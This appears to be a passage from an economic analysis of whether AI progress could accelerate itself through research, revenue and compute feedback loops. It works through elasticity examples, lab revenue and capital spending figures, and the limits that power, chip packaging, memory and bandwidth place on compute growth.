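Let e(Y, I) be the percentage rise in earnings Y when capability I rises by 1 percent, and likewise for other pairs. Ȧ is dA/dt, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Compute has three uses: training new models (C_train), running experiments (C_exp) and running AI systems that do research (C_inf). β is the fishing-out exponent from Jones's equation. Acceleration sustains itself if the following terms add up to more than 1:

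- Research loop: e(Ȧ, I) · e(I, A) / β
- Training loop: e(Y, I) · [e(I, C_train) + e(I, D)]
- Laboratory loop: e(Y, I) · [e(Ȧ, C_exp) + e(Ȧ, C_inf)] · e(I, A) / β

In the research loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI without extra money. In the training loop, better AI earns more, and the earnings pay for training compute and data. In the laboratory loop, the earnings pay for research compute, and capability rises only once that research produces better algorithms.

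Dividing by β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If research becomes 1 percent more productive, A can rise by 1/β percent before the greater difficulty cancels the gain.

An example with invented elasticities shows how the loops work:

| Elasticity | Value |
|---|---|
| Earnings to capability, e(Y, I) | 0.7 |
| Capability to training compute, e(I, C_train) | 0.5 |
| Capability to data, e(I, D) | 0.3 |
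| Capability to algorithmic efficiency, e(I, A) | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic gains to capability, e(Ȧ, I) | 0.4 |
| Algorithmic gains to experimental and inference compute, together | 0.25 |
| Fishing out, β | 0.5 |

The research loop contributes 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.40. In the training loop, 1 percent more capability raises earnings by 0.7 percent, which pays for 0.7 percent more new compute and data each year. That raises capability by 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 percent, so this loop contributes 0.56. The laboratory loop contributes 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.175. The total is 1.135, so growth accelerates, although no loop could sustain the acceleration alone.

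If the supply of data reaches its limit, extra earnings can no longer increase it. The training loop falls to 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, and the total falls to 0.925. The acceleration ends, even though earnings still pay for more compute.

The sum comes from a more general test that uses the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities. The table shows the percentage increase in the yearly addition to each stock (algorithmic efficiency, data and the three kinds of compute) when any one stock is 1 percent larger. In the example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.5 percent and every other stock by 1 percent. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency then rises by 1.62 percent and the yearly additions to the other stocks by about 1.09 percent. Each addition's percentage rise is about 1.08 times that of its stock, so every stock's growth rate goes up. This multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue.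 With saturated data it is 0.96. The eigenvalue differs from the sum of the loops, but both cross 1 at the same point.

A total slightly above 1 produces slow acceleration. The table shows the yearly growth rate of capability, compounded continuously, for both versions of the example. Each version starts on its long-run path, with capability growing by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Total of 1.135 | Total of 0.925 (saturated data) |
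|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 41% |
| 20 | 146% | 35% |
| 30 | 4,100% | 30% |

After ten years capability has grown 430-fold in one case and 93-fold in the other. The first version blows up soon after year 30.

The second version slows down only because nothing outside the loops is growing. If chips became 5 percent cheaper every year, capability growth would settle at 50 percent a year, ten times the rate at which chip prices fall. A total just below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows very fast growth.

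The condition also assumes that a 1 percent rise in earnings buys 1 percent more new compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is reasonable for a single firm, which can expand without much effect on prices, but it is less plausible for the whole industry. If a 1 percent rise in earnings bought only 0.8 percent more of each input, the training and laboratory loops would shrink by a fifth, and the total would be 0.988 even with unlimited data.

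Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated quickly enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a rough probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The ranking is plausible because building another chip factory does not require a new idea. But these judgements apply to a world where AI already does the research, and the chip production loop is also likely to be the slowest.

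### Investment chosen with foresight

In the three-loop condition, investment follows current earnings. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead has an imaginary planner who chooses how much the economy saves and how to divide those savings among chips, software research, hardware research and ordinary capital. The planner maximises the value of all future consumption, with later consumption discounted.

The planner can therefore invest in AI before AI earns anything. If the planner expects large gains later and raises AI investment from 1 to 10 percent of the economy's output, investment grows tenfold without any change in output. Once the share reaches its highest worthwhile level, investment can grow only as fast as output.

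*GATE* slows the initial surge with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the stock of chips or other capital quickly. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land, or replace the planner's perfect foresight with uncertainty about how much compute is needed for automation. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to lower investment. Users can also make the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to others.

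None of the settings describes competing companies, lenders who refuse a loan or stock market investors who change their minds. *GATE* also leaves out the availability and quality of data. In the invented example, it would include the training loop's 0.35 from compute but not the 0.21 from data, so it cannot show whether data saturation would end an acceleration.

### Whether earnings grow faster as they get larger

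If earnings follow the same kind of equation as capital, dY/dt = r·Y^ζ, their percentage growth rate rises with size when the exponent ζ is above 1. For ordinary companies, that rate falls with size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely doubles it in a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic broke this pattern. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. According to You and Bye, the annualized growth factors over these three periods were 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5. Each time revenue quadrupled, the continuously compounded growth rate rose by about a third, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.2. Extrapolating this trend gives infinite revenue in the second half of 2028.

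Three growth rates are too few to establish an exponent, and part of the rise may come from how the companies count revenue. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI, so the combined figure increasingly reflected Anthropic's method, which gives a higher total.

Growth also seems to have slowed within 2026. You and Bye estimate that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such short intervals literally, because the dates and amounts come from scattered reports.

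Anthropic's securities filing gives firmer figures, though they cannot yet settle the matter. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The quarterly gain in dollars also shrank, from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, whereas with any ζ above zero it would grow each quarter.

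Price cuts explain little of this. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. Even at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would multiply by 4.6 in a year, about as fast as the two companies' combined revenue grew in 2025. Growth is still extraordinary, but it no longer speeds up with size.

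You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have caused a temporary spurt in growth when they became reliable enough for general use in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023 and then tripled in 2024. A series of such spurts can look like a rising growth rate if the data end in the middle of one. Whether growth speeds up again would depend on how soon AI systems become good enough for the next large market.

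### How strongly earnings respond to capability

Revenue also grows when more customers adopt existing AI. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. e(Y, I) should include only the revenue growth that comes from better models.

Attributing all revenue growth to better models gives an upper estimate of the training loop. The estimate is for the product e(Y, I)·e(I, C_train), the response of earnings to training compute, which doesn't depend on the scale used to score capability. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If capability depends on the product of the two, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Revenue growth of 4.7-fold in 2025 then implies a response of ln 4.7/ln 15, or 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.42 for 2024 and 0.74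 for 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year across all stages of development, which would reduce the 2025 value to 0.40. The invented example's value of 0.35 for the compute part of the training loop is therefore plausible for the leading AI companies, though adoption by new customers accounts for an unknown share of these estimates.

Output across the whole economy responds far less to growth in effective compute than AI revenue does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year over that time, the response of output is about 0.001, several hundred times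 smaller than that of AI revenue.

Both numbers can be right, because Cunningham and colleagues let Y stand for either a firm's revenue or GDP. An AI company can multiply its revenue by capturing spending that used to go elsewhere, so it has more to invest even if the economy doesn't grow much. Users also often value AI services at more than they pay for them, so revenue misses some of the benefit, but the company can't use that extra value to buy chips.

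Which loops strengthen also depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most customers pay for. If AI gets much better at shortening training runs but only slightly better at office work, the research loop can strengthen while the training and laboratory loops barely change.

### Capital spending and the cash behind it

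Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from about $114 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, describes as nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

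Spending has therefore risen by about 71 percent a year since 2024. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for 2027. That would be a 78 percent increase, so the growth rate would hardly change. Steady percentage growth fits a ζ of 1, the exponential case.

The capital stock gives a different impression. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' cumulative capital spending at more than $2 trillion, including $515 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Planned spending for 2026 therefore equals about 49 percent of what the companies had spent before the year began. Spending $1.3 trillion in 2027 would add another 59 percent to the total.

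In these figures, the capital stock's growth rate rises with its size, so fitting the capital equation to them would give a ζ above 1. But steady exponential spending produces the same pattern for a while. The early stock dates from years of slower investment, so the stock's growth rate rises towards the growth rate of spending and levels off there. Only a continued rise in the growth rate of spending would point to a ζ above 1.

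The companies' own operations no longer cover all of this spending. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. 王 gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| Company | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion |

Together, the four companies' capital spending exceeded their cash from operations by $26 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, also finds that the largest technology companies cannot pay for their spending from operations alone. The companies define these measures somewhat differently, but operations seem to have covered about seven eighths of the spending, and reserves and outside finance the rest.

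Much of the cash from operations comes from advertising, online retail and older cloud services, so it shows that the companies can afford to invest in AI, but not that AI pays for itself. Demand for computing is growing. 王 reports that third-quarter cloud revenue rose by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google, where sales of its own AI chips contributed to the increase. Only Google's cloud revenue grew faster than the four companies' combined capital spending.

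One-off events distort the figures for single quarters. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and built up a stock of chips for sale. Microsoft's positive figure is partly due to outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late, which kept its spending at $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion.

The rating agency S&P expects the free cash flow of six large companies, including these four, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. It could recover because AI revenue catches up with spending, which would strengthen the model's economic loops, or because the companies stop raising their spending, which would weaken the loops.

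Anthropic is closer to the loop in the equations, because AI is its whole business. According to Nolan, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

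Excluding these charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had a profit margin of 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third, or profits of about $2.2 billion and $2.6 billion. Revenue rose by 47 percent, but this adjusted profit rose by only about 16 percent.

This is one case of rising supply prices absorbing part of the gain from better AI, as the economic argument against a ζ above 1 requires. The effect may not last, because Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and expects this long-term capacity to replace what it now buys at short notice. The commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

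### Money raised on expectations

Current earnings could not have funded commitments on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories rely more on investors' expectations than on current revenue for funding. They suggest that Y could also stand for a laboratory's total budget. The elasticity e(Y, I) would then measure how much extra money a better model brings in, whether from customers, lenders or shareholders.

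Under this definition, the loop can be strong long before AI is profitable. A new model that impresses investors may raise a company's budget more than it raises sales. This extra funding can have a large effect on growth even if profits do not change. In the earlier example using Jafari and colleagues' borrowing limit, capital grows by at most 17 percent a year. If lenders and investors provide twice as much, growth rises to 44 percent. If they provide nothing, capital shrinks by 10 percent a year.

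Jafari and colleagues treat outside money as a fixed fraction of existing capital. If investors instead extrapolate recent growth, that fraction would rise when growth speeds up and fall when it slows, strengthening both accelerations and slowdowns. It would also be hard to infer the strength of the loop from a boom, because growth would depend partly on investors' belief that growth will continue.

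Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover hundreds of quarters of operating losses like its latest one, but only about a sixth of its commitments. The chips can arrive even if investors are wrong about AI, but investors have to stay willing to pay for them until earnings can.

### The ceiling set by the whole economy

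Investors cannot put more into AI than the economy produces, however optimistic they are. You and Bye estimate that if the two leading companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They do not offer this as a forecast. Either the growth slows within that time or AI makes the economy much larger.

Investment would reach a limit sooner. If the four companies' capital spending kept rising by 70 percent a year from $730 billion, while world output grew by 3 percent a year from $120 trillion, their spending would go from 0.6 percent of world output to 10 percent in less than six years. It would equal all of world output in about ten years.

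Cunningham and colleagues write that productivity may grow too slowly to support ever-larger investment in AI research. They call this obstacle "running out of GDP", after a forthcoming paper by the economist Basil Halperin. Once AI investment reaches the largest share of GDP that investors and governments will accept, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Cheaper chips would still increase compute, but rising budgets would add almost nothing.

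From then on, the training and laboratory loops depend on how much GDP rises with AI capability, rather than how much AI revenue does. With the other invented elasticities unchanged, the loops add up to more than 1 only if e(Y, I), the percentage rise in GDP from a 1 percent rise in capability, is above 0.57, or above 0.80 once data has saturated. A sector's effect on total output is roughly its share of the economy times its own growth. If AI output has an elasticity of 0.7 and accounts for a tenth of the economy, a 1 percent rise in capability adds 0.07 percent to GDP. AI would have to account for about four fifths of the economy for e(Y, I) to reach 0.57. It could not reach 0.80 even if AI were the entire economy, because e(Y, I) would then be 0.7.

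Revenue-driven acceleration could therefore stall when AI investment reaches its maximum share of GDP, and resume only after AI has taken over most production. This gap narrows if AI raises productivity in other industries by more than its revenue reflects, for example through scientific discoveries. It disappears if the research loop alone exceeds 1, since that loop doesn't need a growing budget. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the research loop below 1 for now.

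### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025) estimate how AI progress would change if spending on compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

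Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of researchers. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the long-run result is

growth of the time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Compute contributes in two ways, through larger training runs and through the algorithms that experiments uncover. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates over the period, which implies that γ was roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

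Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

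The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays more distant milestones by longer because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for the first 28 months and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives after 56 months instead of 42, a delay of just over a year. One twelve doublings away arrives after 140 months instead of 84, a delay of nearly five years.

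The model leaves out AI systems that do research, and Whitfill and colleagues say that it therefore excludes runaway growth from software alone. But the link between compute and progress can hold even when AI systems do research. In the invented example, with data fixed and compute growth set from outside, capability grows 1.25 times as fast as compute in the long run, compared with 0.75 times without AI's contribution to research. Halving compute growth halves capability growth in both cases, and this holds for any research loop below 1, although progress may take longer to slow down.

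Spending had not slowed by the third quarter of 2026. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion of long-run trends, one participant expects growth in compute, now fivefold a year, to slow within about two years. If it does, the delays could be longer than Whitfill and colleagues calculate, because they take spending as given. Slower progress would also slow the growth of AI earnings, leaving less money for the next round of chips.

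## Power, chips and building sites as limits on compute

A company that raises a billion dollars for AI has to buy chips, put them in a building and connect the building to electricity. Each step has its own suppliers and waiting times, so doubling the money rarely doubles the compute right away.

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts.

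Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that additions had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips.

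### The 2024 forecast

In August 2024, the compute in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2×10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest run that each limit would allow by then:

| Limit | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
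| Power across linked sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays inside the training run | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that the run was feasible, and that power would probably bind first and chips second.

Epoch AI estimated the power such a run would need in 2030 by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

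The largest known training run in Epoch AI's latest listing was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. Another 400-fold increase would take 4.3 years at the earlier growth rate, so the forecast for 2030 remains plausible, but its ranking of the limits has held up less well.

### Electricity and permission to build

Single sites have grown faster than the 2024 forecast assumed. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, has 1.1 gigawatts of power, about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would rise from 1.1 to 5 gigawatts in 22 months, reaching the top of the forecast's range in 2028 instead of 2030.

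The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. Together with the growth in site power, this implies that compute per watt rises by about 43 percent a year, compared with the 28 percent that Epoch AI measured for chips between 2010 and 2024. More efficient chips therefore greatly ease the power limit. If world computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 43 percent a year, power demand grows by about 75 percent a year.

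Growth that fast makes waiting times matter. The 2024 study gave these:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | about 5 years |
| Building a transmission line | about 10 years |

An operator whose power demand rises by 75 percent a year has to order three times its present supply if delivery takes two years, and 16 times if it takes five. Few companies can plan that far ahead. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so their operators can't wait for a new transmission line and have to find spare capacity on the existing grid or generate power on site.

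The cost of power is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants to power H100s would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030, because the price of a computing operation is falling faster than the energy it uses. So a company in a hurry can afford to pay well above the normal price for electricity.

Data centre projects also need permission. Amazon bought a data centre campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 megawatts, and two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. New transmission lines and gas pipelines also meet political resistance. When a developer cancels a project for such reasons, total compute falls only if the chips cannot be used elsewhere. One refusal may delay a company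 by the year or two it takes to build at another site, whereas a national restriction could lower total compute for as long as it lasts. As of September 2026, refusals had not stopped the largest sites from growing.

Supplying AI with power will soon get harder. If AI's power demand grows by 75 percent a year from 10 gigawatts in January 2026, the world will be adding 25 gigawatts a year for AI alone by early 2028. That is as much gas power as the United States added in an average year between 2000 and 2010.

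### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A process called advanced packaging mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of these chips. Logic, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but which of the three is scarcest has changed over time.

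Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes chip packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC was packaging about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It planned to more than double that within a year and then expand by 60 percent a year through 2026.

Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. A memory shortage would produce this pattern, but so would designs that use more memory per chip.

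Logic dies were in less short supply than advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could therefore get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but there was almost no packaging or memory left to win from other buyers.

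That slack has shrunk. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported shortages of memory, data centres and wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Even Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the H100's family), which were almost two generations old, were getting more expensive to rent on demand. Old equipment normally gets cheaper, so buyers evidently could not get enough newer chips.

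Chips are scarce because demand has grown faster than production. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for tokens in May 2026 as growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip production has still kept up with the 2024 forecast, whose median estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year from 15 million, it would reach about 590 million by January 2030. If the best-supplied developer had a fifth of these and used 80 percent of its share for training, it would be training with 94 million.

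### Moving data inside a training run

Training compute has grown mainly through larger machines, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems with more than 100,000 chips. These chips process different parts of a batch of text, then must combine their results before starting the next batch. A developer that spreads a run over several sites to get more power has to combine these results over long distances.

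The distance between data centres sets a minimum time for each training update. Epoch AI's 2024 study considers data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.4×10^16 tokens. Under the compute-optimal rule of 0.3·D² operations for D tokens, training on that many tokens would take 6×10^31 operations, 300 times the run forecast for 2030.

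Bandwidth is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each update requires sending about 256 trillion bits, which takes five seconds through one of the best network switches of 2024. With one such switch, the largest compute-optimal run that fits into 300 days is 3×10^28 operations. Doubling the model's size doubles both the time per update and the number of updates, while training compute rises fourfold. The largest possible run is therefore proportional to bandwidth, and seven times the bandwidth would be enough for the 2030 forecast. Epoch AI thought that 8 to 32 switches per pair of data centres were achievable, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

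Delays remain even within a single building, because a larger model has more steps that must happen in sequence. Developers can compensate by processing more tokens per batch, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens improve the model less and less. By the 2024 estimates, these delays would limit a training run to between 15 and 500 times the compute of the run forecast for 2030.

Data movement also affects how much work finished models can do. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which includes the effects of memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Jafari and colleagues suggest that bandwidth may grow so slowly that additional capital stops increasing compute, but these figures are evidence against this.

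### Where chips are scarcer than power

China has plenty of electricity but far fewer advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, against $50,000 at New Carlisle.

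Additional spending at Horinger may buy less compute per dollar. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site's power and capital cost will both have roughly doubled, while its compute will have risen by only 74 percent.

High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production expands. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of about 210-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The memory gap shrinks almost sevenfold, but the total gap only halves because the performance of each chip becomes the limit.

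Smuggling memory would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia either. If Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, in addition to that supply, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Importing finished chips would make more difference. The same analysis estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

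Software is another obstacle to using Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several more years when they can get them.

Another power station would therefore do little for Chinese AI at present, while in the United States it might allow a new data centre to open sooner. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's forecast that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines while power shortages slow the United States.

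### Limits on the level and limits on growth

A grid connection limits how much compute a site can run. Once the site uses all its power, its compute stops growing until chips become more efficient. A chip-packaging industry that can expand by at most 60 percent a year limits how fast compute grows, but compute still passes any given level eventually.

A cap on the level of compute makes C a constant, so the results for fixed resources apply. A cap on its growth rate g lets C rise exponentially, and for p below 1 capability can then keep growing at a rate of α·g/(1−p). The threshold for a blow-up is p = 1 under either cap.

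In the long run, a lower growth rate reduces compute capacity much more than a one-off loss does. World capacity now doubles in about nine months. If half of it were lost at once, growth at the same pace would make up the loss in nine months. If the doubling time rose permanently to 18 months, capacity after four years would be about 6 times today's instead of 40 times.

For a while, a group of companies can increase its compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Suppose they start with a quarter and their compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute has, while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Their share doubles every year and reaches 100 percent after two years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't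 use most AI compute* argues that for scaling to continue, the whole build-out would have to accelerate, which would require dramatic economic changes because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### How much compute capital buys

Jafari and colleagues summarise the effect of chip supply in one inequality:

v_C ≤ g_fab/g_K

Here v_C is the percentage rise in compute for each percent of extra capital, g_fab is the growth rate of chip supply, and g_K is the growth rate of capital. Since v_C equals the growth rate of compute divided by g_K, and compute can't grow faster than chip supply, v_C is at most g_fab/g_K. If capital grows by 40 percent a year and chip supply by 20 percent, v_C is at most 0.5.

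Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has grown by about 71 percent a year since 2024. Spending and the capital stock grow at the same rate in the long run, so this rate can stand in for g_K. The last row of the table instead uses Epoch AI's data on the performance and purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers. All the ratios use continuously compounded rates.

| Measure of compute | Growth of compute | Growth of capital | Ratio |
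|---|---|---|---|
| Planned packaging capacity | 60% a year | 71% a year | 0.9 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 150% a year | 71% a year | 1.7 |
| Performance of leading supercomputers | doubles in 9 months | doubles in 13 months | 1.4 |

The first row measures packaged silicon, and by that measure supply has grown slightly more slowly than spending. The other two measure operations. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also spend on warehouses and ordinary servers, and other companies buy AI chips too. Even so, two of the three ratios are well above 1, which Jafari and colleagues' model does not allow. Their proof that v_C is at most 1 depends on the assumption that each unit of capital adds a fixed amount of compute a year.

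Chips get cheaper per operation. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, a rise of 41 percent a year. If spending rises by 71 percent a year and each dollar buys 41 percent more, new compute grows 2.4-fold a year (1.71 × 1.41), close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

A later version of the inequality adds a term for better chip designs but measures it in tokens per joule. With the 28 percent yearly gain in operations per joule, the limit on v_C becomes 1.3, still below the 1.7 in the table. Energy efficiency is the wrong measure because newer chips draw more power, so output per chip rises faster than output per joule. Total computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google AI chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled.

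A ratio of compute growth to capital growth above 1 does not imply stronger feedback from capital. Suppose compute per dollar rises at a rate h regardless of what anyone spends. If capital grows at a rate g_K, compute grows at g_K + h and the measured ratio is 1 + h/g_K, or about 1.65 with today's figures. If capital growth fell to 10 percent a year, the ratio would jump to about 4.5, although the slowdown would not increase the compute that an extra dollar buys.

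Only the 1 belongs in the total feedback exponent. With α at 0.4 and capital growing in proportion to capability, compute contributes 0.40 to the total. Using the measured ratio instead would raise this to 0.66 and could make a stable system look explosive. Falling chip prices are an outside input, as in the three-loop example, and would count as feedback only to the extent that AI itself, or the money it earns, brings them down.

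Another weakness of the inequality is that g_fab also depends on money. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity because customers were ordering more chips. The limit is firm only over periods too short for new factories to open. If investors suddenly doubled the growth rate of capital, the upper bound on v_C would halve at first, and much of the extra money would go into higher prices. The bound would recover as suppliers caught up.

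### Energy ceilings in the distant future

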